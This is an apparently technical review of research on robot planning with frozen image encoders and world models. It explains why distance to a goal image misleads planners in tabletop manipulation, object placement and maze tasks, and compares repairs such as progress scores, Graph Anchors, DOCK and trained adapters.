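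Jia and colleagues then shortened the tasks to goals 30 steps away, using the part of each expert run in which the object moved most. A DINO-WM planner brought the object within 5 cm of its goal in 80 of these 112 tasks, even though it relied on learned predictions. So the arm's large share of the distance hurts planning when the robot first has to move its hand somewhere else, but it does not stop a planner from moving objects when the goal is close and the hand is already near the object.

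### Changing the score, then changing the target

Sakib and colleagues next replaced the distance with other scores built on the same frozen DINOv2 features. They then returned to the distance and replaced the goal image instead. All results below use exact dynamics.

| Score and target | Object episodes solved, of 72 | Drawer-close (%) | Reach-wall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released distance, final goal image | 0 | 100 | 96 |
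| TEMPO, an estimate of the time left | 0 | 100 | 42 |
| Image-only score for reaching, then changing the scene | 4 | 83 | 67 |
| State score trained with the simulator's labels | 8 | 100 | 58 |
| Progress score, one round of training on the planner's states | 40 | 100 | 92 |
| Progress score, two rounds | 49 | 100 | 83 |
| Released distance, demonstration frame 20 steps ahead | 65 | not run | not run |

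TEMPO, a method by Moukheiber, Xue and Chen, scores an image by how long the robot should need to get from it to the goal. That could in principle solve the problem, since a scene with an untouched object is many steps from completion whatever the arm's pose. Sakib and colleagues attribute its result of zero to the arm's travel time, which they say still dominates the estimate. In a recording of a successful run, the arm's pose alone is often enough to predict how much time is left, so a network may learn to estimate time while largely ignoring the object.

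The reach-wall result does not fit this explanation well. A score dominated by the arm's travel time should do well on a task that only requires moving the arm, but TEMPO succeeded 42% of the time there, far below the plain distance's success rate. The version trained for this test may have been poor. Time-based scores have worked elsewhere. Yu (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, trained a similar one on recorded runs and raised average success from 32.7% to 63.0% across four navigation and manipulation benchmarks, with the encoder and predictor unchanged. TEMPO's zero is better evidence about these six tasks than about time-based scores in general.

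The state score was trained with privileged labels, which are information from the simulator that a real robot would lack. It still solved only eight episodes, all in the plate task. Good information about a scene is evidently not enough if the score is unreliable in the states that a planner reaches. A score based only on the object's position would stay flat until the hand touched the object, so it would not guide the planner in moving the hand there.

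The progress score deals with both problems. Before contact it measures the distance from the hand to the object, and after contact the distance from the object to its goal. Sakib and colleagues trained it on states that the planner had visited, so its training data included the kinds of failure that demonstrations leave out. With this score, the planner solved 40 episodes after one round of training and 49, or 68%, after two. The second round raised success on the button task from 3 to 10 of the 12 episodes, but lowered it on opening a drawer from 10 to 3.

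This is the strongest evidence that the score caused the zero success rate. Changing only the score was enough to solve two thirds of the episodes, with the same encoder, search, simulator and distance to the goal. It also shows that a distant goal is not an obstacle in itself if the score rewards approaching the object. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of the arm's share of the encoder distance, because the progress score changed several things at once, including the reward for approaching.

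When the repaired score was used with learned predictions again, success fell back to near zero. Sakib and colleagues attribute this to predicted embeddings that are too coarse to show fine contact between hand and object. Jia and colleagues' measurements on their near-goal tasks support this explanation. DINO-WM predicted a distance of 0.58 for the expert's actions, which actually lead to a distance of zero, and 0.32 for the planner's own choices. In all 68 cases where the planner's best-scoring candidate failed, the real distance was larger than the predicted one, typically by a factor of 2.3. On Meta-World, a planner therefore needs both a better score and a better predictor, and improving only one may not raise the success rate.

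### Why a nearer target moves the object

The last row of the table keeps the original distance, which still has the arm bias. For the goal image, Sakib and colleagues used the frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration of the same episode. The robot solved 65 of the 72 episodes, with 6 of 12 on pushing and 59 of 60 on the other five tasks.

Opening a drawer shows how intermediate frames from a demonstration can help. In the final image, the drawer is open and the hand is in front of the cabinet. The robot can reduce its distance to that image by moving its hand there through empty air, without opening the drawer. In the demonstration, the hand first goes to the handle and then pulls. Matching a frame from the first part brings the robot's hand to the handle, and frames from the second part show the hand and drawer a little further out. If the robot matches the hand's pose in each frame in turn,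 the drawer has to move with it. The score still depends mostly on arm pose, but along this route arm pose is a good guide to progress.

Pushing is less certain, perhaps because the object is loose. The hand can follow the recorded path closely and still lose the object, and matching the next arm pose then does not bring it back. *Meta-World*'s reward formula for this task includes a bonus for closing the gripper on the object, a small movement that changes only a few image patches.

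Sakib and colleagues call the 65 of 72 result a privileged upper bound. The demonstration comes from the test episode itself, so it starts with the object in the same place and already contains a solution the robot could replay. The test also used exact dynamics, and a learned predictor might have spoiled this repair as it spoiled the progress score.

The new target is nearer than the old one and lies on a route that moves the object. The Meta-World test cannot separate the effects of these two differences because, unlike Push-T, it has no condition with a near target off the recorded route.

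### The parked pusher in Push-T

For Push-T, the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, Sakib and colleagues used LeWM, the world model from *LeWorldModel* (2026). LeWM learns its encoder and predictor together. The encoder is frozen during planning but, unlike DINOv2, was trained on images of Push-T. It represents each image as a single vector of 192 numbers, so the bias here cannot come from weighting patches equally.

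LeWM solved 89% of goals that were 25 steps away, but only 41% at 50 steps and 5% at 150. In the long runs, it often moved the pusher to its final position but left the block behind. Only 28% of its decisions reduced the block's true error, which combines position and angle.

The ordinary ranking test did little to reveal this problem. Sakib and colleagues linked recorded frames into a graph and measured each frame's distance from the goal in links, or hops. LeWM's distance correctly identified the better of two neighbouring frames 91% of the time at one hop from the goal and 74% at six hops. But when they ranked states by the block's true progress alone, LeWM's distance was right only 54% of the time, compared with 68% for the number of hops. They attribute this to the moving pusher, which accounts for most of the change in the image. As with DINOv2, the information was present, since a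 linear readout explained 98% of the variation in the block's position and 92% in its angle.

The 54% should be treated with caution because it is hard to reconcile with Sakib and colleagues' breakdown by how far the block was from its goal. Close to the goal, LeWM's distance was right 80% of the time and the hop count 78%. In the middle range they were right 50% and 55% of the time, and far away both scored 53%. The hop count's largest advantage in any group is 5 points, so no average of the groups can produce the overall gap of 14. Either the overall figures include pairs of states that the groups leave out, or one set of figures is wrong. Both sets are consistent with LeWM's distance being close to chance unless the block is already near its goal.

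These runs used learned predictions, so the 5% could have causes other than a bad score. In the Push-T tests by Jia and colleagues, where goals were only 30 steps away, a known solution scored better than anything the planner had tried in 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28. In those failures, the search missed a plan that the score would have picked. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to the goal, however, the score, applied to predictions, ranked a failed plan above the solution in half of DINO-WM's failures.

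### Graph Anchors

Sakib and colleagues designed Graph Anchors, a method that supplies near targets without a demonstration of the test episode. It leaves the encoder, the predictor and the CEM search unchanged. The steps below use the settings for tasks with contact.

1. Encode every fifth frame of the world model's training recordings. Each becomes a node of a graph, which has about 460,000 nodes for Push-T.
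2. Link each node to the next one in the same recording. These links run forwards only and cost 1, and each stands for a movement that really happened.
3. Link each node to its ten nearest neighbours by embedding distance, in both directions, but only if they are closer than a typical five-step move. Almost all of these links join different recordings. Each costs λ = 3.
4. Find the nodes closest to the current image and the goal image, and compute the cheapest route between them.
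5. Follow the route until it has covered K = 2 recorded moves, not counting jumps between recordings. The node reached is the anchor. If the goal is nearer than that, or the graph has no route to it, aim at the goal itself.
6. Run CEM with plans of two action blocks (ten steps), and score each plan by its closest approach to the anchor.
7. Execute the best plan up to the point of closest approach, take a new picture, and repeat from step 4.

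With ẑₕ for the predicted embedding after each block and zₐ for the anchor's embedding, the score in step 6 is

$$C = \min_{h} \lVert \hat z_h - z_a \rVert_2^2 .$$

Scoring the closest approach instead of the last frame means that a plan loses nothing by passing through the anchor and carrying on.

The method still depends on embedding distance, but only over short ranges, where it is accurate. On Push-T, the block's position typically differs by only 1.2 pixels between linked neighbours from different recordings, compared with 120 pixels between two frames picked at random. Sakib and colleagues also applied the method to mazes, where the main problem is a distant goal behind walls.

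The planner gives jumps more weight than recorded moves to keep pushes intact. Suppose one route to the goal has 12 recorded moves in a row, and another has six recorded moves and three jumps. If every link has a weight of 1, the second route has the lower total, 9 against 12. But at each jump the block may be in a slightly different place in the new recording, and no push connects the two positions. With a jump weight of λ = 3, the second route totals 15, so the planner takes the first. On real Push-T routes, this weighting raised the share of links that were recorded moves from 47% to 82%.

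The table shows success on Push-T goals 150 steps away. The planners aimed at the goal ran on two sets of 50 episodes, and those aimed at an anchor ran on three sets.

| Planner | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| LeWM, aimed at the goal | 5 |
| LeWM, aimed at the goal, scored by closest approach | 9 |
| Anchor 6 moves ahead, jumps cost 1 | 30 |
| Anchor 3 moves ahead, jumps cost 1 | 30 |
| Anchor 3 moves ahead, jumps cost 3 | 72 |
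| Anchor 2 moves ahead, jumps cost 3 | 71 |

The rows with an anchor three moves ahead provide the comparison missing from Meta-World. A near target alone gave 30%, and a near target on a mostly unbroken recorded route gave 72%. The anchor on the unbroken route can also be further away, because jumps count towards the three moves only when they have a weight of 1. This is unlikely to explain the gain, since moving the anchor from three moves to six made no difference when jumps had a low weight.

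Results from a rival method, NGC, show that ranking the block's progress better would not have been enough. NGC replaces the distance to the goal with the length of a route through a graph of 5,000 recorded frames, ignoring the order in which they were recorded. In Sakib and colleagues' rebuilt version, route length ranked the block's progress correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 64.9% for Graph Anchors. But in about two thirds of the links on NGC's routes, the block moved more than 15 pixels without any push, and the method solved only 11% of the 150-step goals.

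Recorded routes help less when the robot has to grasp something. On a task with a cube, again with goals 150 steps away, the contact settings raised success from 26% to 39%. Anchored Planning, the method proposed in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, reached 53% on the cube task and 65% on Push-T by following a single matching recording, though it had the advantage of being given the true number of steps to the goal. With the settings meant for mazes, the robot never touched the cube in 15 of 40 failures. An arm that misses the cube can follow the rest of the recorded route without moving the cube.

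The 71% on Push-T may also be somewhat too high. Sakib and colleagues removed each test episode from the graph so that the planner could not replay it. Jia and colleagues, who also retrieved Push-T demonstrations, left out both the test trajectory and its 101 noisy variants. If Sakib's graph still contained such variants, the planner had near copies of the solution, much like the privileged demonstration in the Meta-World test.

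## Object placement scored mostly by background and robot

When a robot places an object, success depends on where the object ends up, not on where the arm is. In November 2026, Liu and Ding tested whether goal distance reflects this, using simulated scenes and exact dynamics. Background and robot patches made up 97% of the distance, which barely tracked how far the object was from its goal. They also built a replacement score, DOCK, which estimates the object's position. Its results help show how much of the failure came from using goal distance as the score.

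### 108,000 outcomes in two orders

The study covers six task families: reaching, picking, placing and three combinations of them. Each family contributes 60 of the 360 starting states, all taken from the same point partway through planning runs. The 300 action sequences for each state come from the first round of the search, before it narrows to a few similar plans. Liu and Ding ranked the resulting 108,000 outcomes by goal distance and by a reference cost computed from the simulator's true positions.

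The reference cost has three parts. With all lengths in centimetres, they are

$$r = \frac{d_{\text{hand}}}{20}, \qquad p = \frac{\max(0,\, 5 - h)}{5}, \qquad q = \frac{d_{\text{goal}}}{15},$$

where d_hand is the distance from the hand to the object, h is how far the object has been lifted, and d_goal is the distance from the object to its goal. Reaching tasks use r, placing tasks use q, and picking tasks use r + p, with or without a separate reach. Tasks that combine picking with placing use all three. If the hand is 10 cm from the object, the object has risen 2 cm and the goal is 30 cm away, the cost is 0.5 + 0.6 + 2 = 3.1.

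Liu and Ding ranked outcomes by goal distance using a world model's predicted embeddings, then using the real final images. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.711, but neither agreed with the reference cost. Its correlation with goal distance was 0.006 for predicted outcomes and 0.026 for real ones, so better predictions would have made almost no difference here. Other frozen encoders did little better. Liu and Ding tried variants of DINOv2, DINOv3, V-JEPA 2 and R3M on these outcomes, and none went above 0.144.

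The reference cost is also flawed because, as written, its formula gives no credit for lifting an object once the robot has set it down at its original height. In the combined tasks, an object hovering just above the goal can therefore score better than one resting on it. A second test avoids this problem by using only success and failure. Its AUC is how often a successful candidate has a lower cost than a failed one. Over the 87 states with both kinds of outcome, the AUC averaged 0.514 (95% interval 0.483 to 0.545), where 0.5 is chance.

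### Which patches make up the distance

Liu and Ding next measured how much each image region contributed to the distance. They split each DINOv3 patch's squared difference among background, robot and object according to how much of the patch each covered. The background accounted for 64.1% of the total, the robot for 33.1% and the object for 2.8%.

A large share does not necessarily give a region much influence on the planner, since an amount that is the same for every candidate cannot change their order. Liu and Ding therefore also measured how far each region's part of the cost rises and falls with the total. With S for the region's part and T for the total, the region's share of the variation among candidates is

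$$v = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(S, T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)} .$$

The shares of the three regions add up to 1, and the object's was 0.31%.

That figure may make the score look worse than it is, because many candidates had little chance to move the object. In 59 of the 60 states from the placing family, the robot was not touching the object. The object's distance from the goal typically varied by only 6.7 mm across all 300 outcomes, and an object that hardly moves cannot contribute much to the variation in any score. The 2.8% is more informative because it is based on comparing each outcome with the goal image and doesn't depend on the candidates differing from one another.

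The same problem affects a test of what the features contain. Liu and Ding trained a small network to read task progress from DINOv3's features, averaged over the whole image. Its ranking's correlation with the true ranking was 0.940 for reaching, 0.218 for picking and 0.010 for placing. They take this to mean that the features capture the arm more readily than the object. But the placing test required the network to order positions a few millimetres apart, and even the readout that Liu and Ding later trained to locate objects has a typical error of 12 mm.

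The split by region also has a more basic weakness, because patch encoders mix information across the image and a difference at a background patch may be due to the object or the arm. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found an extreme form of this mixing in DINOv2, where a few patches with unusually large values hold information about the whole image and lose detail about their own square. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes these patches as typical of uniform background, such as a bare wall. DINOv3 has extra slots, called registers, to hold the whole-image information, which should reduce the extreme form, but the ordinary mixing remains.

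The 2.8% is thus the share found at the object's patches, and the object's full influence could be larger. Sakib and colleagues avoided this problem by moving the hand and the object separately and measuring the whole change in distance, wherever in the image it appeared.

### Twenty-one objects already in the gripper

Liu and Ding's placement benchmark better tests whether the score can track an object. It has 21 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens. Every run starts just after the robot has picked up the object, so moving the arm also moves the object. The goal image comes from an expert demonstration, and a task counts as solved if the object ends within 15 cm of its goal, which is lenient compared with the 2 to 7 cm limits of the Meta-World tasks.

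Planning used CEM with 300 candidates and 10 elites in each of eight rounds. The robot made six decisions and moved for a quarter of a second after each, for a total of 1.5 seconds of movement. The simulator supplied the futures for every score except V-JEPA 2-AC with its own predictor.

Liu and Ding rendered every scene twice, once normally and once with the arm removed, so the object appears to float. In the table, ρ is the rank correlation between the score and the object's true distance from its goal over the first 300 candidates. The distances are averages at the end of planning.

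| Score | No arm: ρ | No arm: final distance (cm) | No arm: solved | Arm drawn: ρ | Arm drawn: final distance (cm) | Arm drawn: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, all patches | 0.045 | 41.2 | 8 | 0.200 | 48.7 | 3 |
| DINOv3, pooled over the object | 0.346 | 30.0 | 9 | 0.114 | 46.5 | 5 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder, all patches | 0.009 | 47.5 | 6 | 0.153 | 41.4 | 3 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with its own predictor | – | 55.7 | 1 | – | 54.7 | 0 |
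| Centre of the object's mask | 0.868 | 19.4 | 9 | 0.452 | 23.2 | 8 |
| Centre and size of the mask | 0.837 | 17.9 | 10 | 0.213 | 26.9 | 7 |
| DOCK on DINOv3 | 0.915 | 15.5 | 15 | 0.435 | 20.7 | 12 |
| DOCK on V-JEPA 2 | 0.894 | 16.1 | 15 | 0.395 | 24.0 | 9 |
| True object position | 1.000 | 12.6 | 15 | 1.000 | 12.6 | 15 |

The most surprising result is the 0.045 for all DINOv3 patches without the arm. The arm's size cannot explain this poor ranking. The camera does not move, so without the arm, the object's position is nearly the only difference between a candidate's final image and the goal image.

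The distance probably plateaus when the object is far from its goal, in which case it should become useful only once the object is nearly in place. Only four of the 21 tasks had a candidate in the first set that brought the object within 15 cm of its goal. The DINOv3 distance ranked such a candidate first in all four tasks without the arm drawn, but in only one with it. The other encoders did so in one to three of the four tasks without the arm and in at most one with it. Four tasks are very few, but they suggest that the score is flat when the object is far from its goal, and that the arm outweighs the object's contribution even when the object is close.

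Jia and colleagues found goal distance more reliable in the same simulator, which fits this explanation. On short RoboCasa tasks, as on Meta-World, they judged goal distance reliable for real outcomes and attributed the planners' failures to its poor ranking of predicted outcomes. The goals were close enough to reach with a single plan, so a successful candidate ended with an image very similar to the goal.

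Drawing the arm raised DINOv3's rank correlation from 0.045 to 0.200 but cut the number of solved tasks from eight to three. The correlation may have risen because the arm is holding the object, so when the arm is far from its goal pose, the object is usually far from its goal too. This makes the score a rough guide to the right direction but does not help identify the best candidate. With the arm drawn, the top-ranked candidate left the object 17.3 cm further from the goal than the best available candidate did, compared with 12.7 cm without the arm. Liu and Ding tested the all-patch distance with seven versions of frozen encoders. Drawing the arm lowered the number of solved tasks for six and left the seventh unchanged.

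V-JEPA 2-AC solved only one task with its own predictor, although Assran and colleagues had used this model to move objects with real arms. The planner solved six when it used the same encoder but took future states from the simulator, so prediction errors explain part of the failure. These errors may be unusually large in the public version of the model, because Terver and colleagues found a bug in its training code that taught the predictor, in one part of the training, to repeat its own previous prediction instead of predicting the next step. After they fixed the bug and retrained the model, it planned much better on recorded robot videos. It also succeeded in 33% of their own RoboCasa placing tasks, though these differ from Liu and Ding's.

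### Masking the robot or the object

If the wrong parts of the image dominate the distance, an obvious repair is to leave them out. Engineers tried this before they used frozen encoders for planning. *Know Thyself* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes planners that compared raw pixels and often matched the arm's position in the goal image while ignoring the object. The paper's method uses the robot's joint angles and a model of its shape to identify the robot's pixels and leave them out of the comparison.

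In 100 simulated pushing tasks with exact dynamics, this raised the rate of getting the object within 1 cm of its goal from 16% to 95%. The goal images showed no robot, which was about the worst case for the plain pixel distance, because the planner lowered that distance by moving the arm out of the picture instead of pushing the object. The benefit was much smaller in a test with a 5 cm tolerance and a world model trained on the same arm. There the full method, which also changed the world model, solved 92 of 100 pushes, and the standard one solved 86.

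Leaving the robot out of the score creates a new loophole, since the arm can hide a misplaced object by covering it. Hu and colleagues say this did not happen in practice, because their search was strong enough to find the real solution. Still, adding a second camera raised pick-and-place success from 8 to 14 out of 20.

The images without an arm in Liu and Ding's benchmark go further than this repair, because nothing hides the object or the scene behind it. Yet the DINOv3 distance solved only eight of 21 tasks with them. One likely reason is that Hu and colleagues' objects had to move only 10 cm, so a plan could bring them all the way to the goal. Another is that an unchanged background adds nothing to a distance between raw pixels, while an encoder's background patches can change when something moves elsewhere in the image.

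Liu and Ding also tried masks of the object, which the simulator supplied. Three of the variants keep the patch-by-patch comparison but weight it by how much of each patch the object covers, and each has an obvious weakness:

- Weighting by the object's place in the goal image means that the score looks only at the spot where the object should be. It is flat until the object arrives there.
- Weighting by the object's place in the candidate image compares the object with whatever the goal image shows at that spot, which is usually a piece of counter or wall. This gives no information about how far away the goal is.
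- Using both sets of patches combines the two comparisons, but neither measures the distance between the two places.

With the arm masked out, the rank correlations for DINOv3 were −0.002, −0.078 and −0.011, all slightly worse than with no mask. Scoring this way solved eight, two and three tasks, respectively.

Pooling averages the features of the object's patches in each image and compares the two averages, regardless of where the object is. This raised the correlation to 0.346 and solved nine tasks. But the average mostly reflects the object's appearance, and a mug looks much the same on the counter and in the sink. DINO's training probably makes the average even less sensitive to placement, because it rewards matching outputs for different crops of a photograph, in which the same thing appears at different positions.

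*Causal-JEPA* (2026) also found that object-centred features are not enough by themselves. It replaced DINO-WM's patches with a few vectors, each meant to represent one object, and left everything else unchanged. Performance on Push-T, the block-pushing task, dropped sharply. Hiding whole objects during training and having the model predict them brought performance back to about the level of patch-based models. This experiment changed the predictions as well as the score, so it is less direct evidence about the distance than Liu and Ding's.

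A simpler score, which uses no encoder, ranked the outcomes much better than any of these. It measures the distance in pixels between the centres of the object's mask in the two images. Its rank correlation was 0.868, and the object ended 19.4 cm from the goal on average, compared with 30.0 cm for pooling. It still solved only nine tasks, partly because moving an object towards or away from the camera may hardly shift its centre in the image. Using the mask's size as a clue to depth cut the loss from choosing the wrong first candidate from 5.0 to 2.3 cm and solved one more task.

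The mask-based position scores and DOCK also penalise candidates in which the object is out of sight, whereas the frozen-feature scores fall back on the whole-image distance. That distance can fall when the object leaves the picture, because the image then differs from the goal only where the object should be, and not also where it was wrongly placed. When Liu and Ding compared only candidates with a visible object, pooling reached 0.420 and the mask centre 0.870, so this difference does not explain the better ranking.

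### Learning position from the gripper

DOCK keeps the pooled object features but learns to turn them into a position. The training uses the fact that an object in a firm grip moves with the gripper, whose position the robot can calculate from its joint angles. It works as follows:

1. In simulation, the robot carries objects around along 9,951 different paths. Liu and Ding render the images without the arm, so that the network can't use the arm to infer where the object is.
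2. For two frames i and j from the same stretch of firm grip, the joint angles give the gripper's displacement d between them. Only pairs with at least 5 mm of movement and at most 2° of rotation count. This leaves about 404,000 training pairs, with displacements from half a centimetre to more than 90 cm.
3. The encoder processes each whole image, and the features of the object's patches are averaged into one vector z of 1,024 numbers.
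4. A small network f turns z into three coordinates. Training reduces the size of

$$f(z_j) - f(z_i) - \frac{d}{10\ \text{cm}} ,$$

so that a 12 cm movement along one axis should change one coordinate by 1.2 and leave the others alone.

5. To plan, the robot applies f to the candidate's final image and to the goal image. The straight-line distance between the two results, times 10 cm, is the cost.

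Nobody has to label where an object is, because training uses only differences between positions. The origin of the coordinates is arbitrary and cancels out when the planner compares two images of the same scene. Liu and Ding also train the encoder's last eight layers and a predictor of how the object's features will change as the robot acts, but they do not use the predictor in the planning tests.

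DOCK solved 15 of the 21 tasks without the arm, as many as a score based on the object's true position. The true-position score also failed on five of the six tasks that DOCK failed, which suggests that the search or the short time limit was the cause. In the sixth, the object was hidden in the goal image, so DOCK had no target and the robot stayed still.

DOCK changes both the encoder and the score, so a version with a frozen encoder is better evidence about the cause. With frozen DINOv3 features and the same masks, replacing the pooled distance with a trained position readout raised the number of solved tasks from 9 to 14. The frozen features evidently encoded the object's position well enough for most of the tasks, but the pooled distance used it poorly. Sakib and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their linear readout in Meta-World.

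The exact counts are less reliable than this overall pattern. Liu and Ding also froze DINOv3 and trained a second readout afterwards, without the predictor. The second readout left objects only 1.7 cm further from their goals on average, but solved ten tasks instead of 14. Many objects probably ended close to the 15 cm limit, where a small change in distance can turn a success into a failure. DOCK's lead over the best mask-based score also comes from five tasks, although DOCK solved the other ten too. If the two scores were equally good, all five differences would favour DOCK about once in 32 times.

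Training the encoder made more difference when the arm was visible. DOCK then solved 12 tasks and the frozen-encoder version solved eight, though neither had seen the arm in training. DOCK still solved three fewer tasks than the true-position score, and its ranking of the first candidates fell from 0.915 to 0.435, slightly below the mask centre's 0.452. The arm may partly cover the object, which shifts the object's visible centre and leaves fewer patches to average.

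DOCK is further from working on a real robot than its use of joint angles suggests. The simulator supplies the object masks in both training and planning. Liu and Ding suggest that a video segmentation program could supply them instead, but errors in those masks would affect the score. They also used the simulator to discard training pairs in which the object had not moved as the gripper's motion implied, and a real robot could not make that check in the same way. The outcomes DOCK ranks also come from the simulator, so the results do not show how well it would rank predicted ones.

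Each model comes from a single training run. The three repeats that Liu and Ding report use the same trained network and the same random seed for the search, so they do not show how much another training run would change the results. The training data came from the same 21 kitchens as the benchmark, and the benchmark's goal positions partly determined where more data was collected.

Tests in new kitchens avoid that overlap. In ten tasks with new objects, DOCK on DINOv3 solved four or five, and pooled DINOv3 features solved four. In nine tasks with new kinds of object, DOCK solved five and pooling solved three. DOCK's ranking held up better than its planning, with correlations of 0.796 and 0.740 on the two sets, against 0.291 and 0.482 for pooling. With the arm drawn, DOCK solved only two tasks in each set, while pooling solved one in the first and two in the second. These tests did not include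 a true-position score, so it is unclear how many failures the search caused.

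## Mazes where states behind a wall score as close to the goal

When a wall separates a robot from its goal, the camera image may nearly match the goal image even though the route is long, and the robot may have to move away from the goal to reach a doorway. On the tabletop, the arm accounted for too much of the distance to the goal image. A maze has no arm and no object to move, so its errors have a different cause.

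All the maze results here come from simulated point agents, dots that move in two dimensions under an overhead camera. The I-JEPA and DINOv2 encoders learned from photographs and were not trained on mazes. LeWM, the model whose pusher left the block behind in Push-T, learned its encoder from recordings of the task itself before researchers froze it, so unfamiliar images can't explain LeWM's failures.

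### Two rooms and one doorway

In November 2026, Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested frozen encoders in two mazes. DotWall has two rooms joined by one doorway, and PointMaze is a U-shaped corridor. To examine the score without a planner or a world model, they drew two heatmaps of the ball's legal positions for a given goal. One showed the encoder's distance between the goal image and an image of the ball at each position. The other showed the length of the shortest legal path from each position to the goal.

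With both I-JEPA and DINOv2, the goal distance often ranked positions near the goal correctly. Further away, some positions across a wall had a low goal distance, and moving towards the only passage often didn't lower the distance. Which encoder did better depended on the goal.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then planned with CEM, using I-JEPA and a world model trained on 1,600 recorded runs per maze. The table shows how many of 50 cases per maze the agent solved within 100 steps, first with the raw distance and then with a small trained correction called an adapter.

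| Cases | Raw distance | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| DotWall, all | 27 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Goal in the same room | 21 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Goal in the other room | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Goal in the other room, wall blocks the straight path | 4 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| PointMaze, all | 41 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| No detour | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Detour around the central wall | 16 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

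In two of the other-room cases, the straight line to the goal went through the doorway, and the raw distance solved both. This suggests that the wall caused the other failures, but goals in the other room are probably also further away, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the wall from that of how far away the goal is.

### An adapter trained outward from the goal

The adapter is a small network that changes each patch's vector before the planner computes the distance. The world model still receives the original vectors. Training uses the fact that the raw distance already works near the goal:

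1. Start with an adapter that changes nothing.
2. Place the agent at various points near a goal, let it plan, and record the runs.
3. Take pairs of images from each successful run and train the adapter to give the later image a lower goal distance than the earlier one. Cut out loops first, since an agent that returns to the same place has made no progress.
4. Add pairs from failed runs, ranking their images by how close they come to successful routes to the same goal.
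5. Repeat with starting points further out, until they cover the maze.

For an earlier image e and a later image l, with c for the adapted goal distance, training minimises

$$\max\{0,\; m + c(l) - c(e)\} .$$

This is zero once the later image's distance is lower by at least the margin m. The method doesn't need the true path length, but it does need a signal of success and the freedom to start the agent almost anywhere. DotWall alone took 6,121 training runs, and a task with more dimensions than a ball's two coordinates would need many more starting points.

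In DotWall, the adapter solved 22 additional cases and lost none, with the encoder, world model, search settings, starts, goals and random seeds unchanged. The adapter was trained only on images of states the agent had actually reached, so it could not have learned to correct the world model's prediction errors. The cost function therefore caused almost all of the DotWall failures.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos also moved the wall and doorway to make four new layouts and tested how well the distance ordered pairs of positions in them. For positions across the wall from the goal, the raw distance put 48.5% of pairs in the right order, which is about chance. The adapter, trained only on the old layout, raised this to 77.1%. Near the doorway, the raw distance increased on 39.2% of steps that shortened the legal path, while the adapted distance increased on 15.6%. However, the new layouts were similar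 to the old one, and the test did not include planning.

### Ranking accuracy a few hops from the goal

Sakib and colleagues measured how quickly the distance loses its direction. They used Two-Room, which is much like DotWall, and PointMaze-Medium, a maze with more corridors than the U-shaped one. They linked recorded frames into a graph using the agent's true positions, with each hop covering at most about five steps of movement. They then took a frame h hops from the goal g and two of its neighbours, u and u′, of which u is truly nearer to the goal. With z for a frame's embedding, the directional ranking accuracy is

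$$\rho(h) = \Pr\bigl[\lVert z_u - z_g\rVert^2 < \lVert z_{u'} - z_g\rVert^2\bigr] .$$

As before, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Sakib and colleagues compared six representations: raw pixels, DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP, V-JEPA 2 and LeWM. Accuracy fell from 0.85–0.98 one hop from the goal to 0.52–0.65 six hops away on PointMaze-Medium, and from 0.88–0.99 to 0.50–0.57 on Two-Room. They conclude that this short range comes from comparing two whole images, because raw pixels, which involve no network, lose information about direction at the same rate.

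As with a small object on a table, the raw pixel difference stops growing once the dot no longer overlaps its place in the goal image. An encoder could do better, but these encoders mostly did not.

Sakib and colleagues also checked LeWM without using the graph. They took a frame from a recording and a goal from later in the same recording, and tested whether the next frame, five steps on, had a lower goal distance than the previous one. On PointMaze-Medium, it did 98% of the time when the goal was 15 steps ahead, 66% at 30 steps and 32% at 50 steps. At 50 steps, moving to the state with the lower distance would usually have taken the agent backwards along the recording.

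Longer training made little difference. In a larger maze, LeWM's accuracy at six hops rose from 0.55 to 0.57 over ten passes through the data, still below the 0.59 for raw pixels.

Heavier search helped somewhat, and most of the gain came from longer plans. The table shows success when LeWM's planner aimed directly at the goal image and scored each plan by the closest it came to that image.

| Plan length (steps) | Candidates | PointMaze-Medium, goal 200 steps away (%) | Two-Room, goal 75 steps away (%) |
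|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 | 6 | 58 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 14 | 56 |
| 100 | 300 | 22 | 76 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 28 | 77 |

Longer plans probably helped because more of them ended near the goal, where the distance is reliable. With nearby targets from Graph Anchors, the planner reached 89% and 94% success using only 50-step plans and 300 candidates. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) kept the plan length fixed and quadrupled the number of candidates, which raised LeWM's success by at most 3.2 percentage points on any of four tasks. More candidates did little harm, unlike in the simulated kitchen, but they could not make up for a distance that fails to guide the planner toward the goal.

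### How progress becomes a random walk

Sakib and colleagues explain the effect of a directionless score by looking at drift, the average change in the number of hops to the goal per decision. Suppose each decision moves the agent s hops, bringing it closer with probability p and taking it further away otherwise. The average change is then

$$(1-2p)\,s .$$

If p is above one half, the agent needs about D/((2p − 1)s) decisions to reach a goal D hops away. If p is exactly one half, the average change is zero and the agent moves like a random walker, whose typical displacement after T decisions is s√T. Covering D hops then takes about (D/s)² decisions, so doubling the distance quadruples that number.

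On PointMaze-Medium, a goal 200 steps away is about 34 hops away. The agent has 16 decisions, each worth roughly five hops. A random walker would need about 46 decisions to reach the goal. To finish in 16, the probability p that a decision moves the agent closer must be at least 0.71. In the tests, 48% of LeWM's decisions ended closer to the goal, and it solved 13% of the episodes. With Graph Anchors, 72% of decisions ended closer, and the success rate was 85%.

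Sakib and colleagues also prove a limit on luck. If no decision moves the agent more than s hops and the drift is never towards the goal, the chance of reaching it within T decisions is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2Ts^2}\right) .$$

With these numbers the limit is 24%, so LeWM's 13% is about what a planner without direction could achieve. But five hops is a rough figure, and real decisions vary in length.

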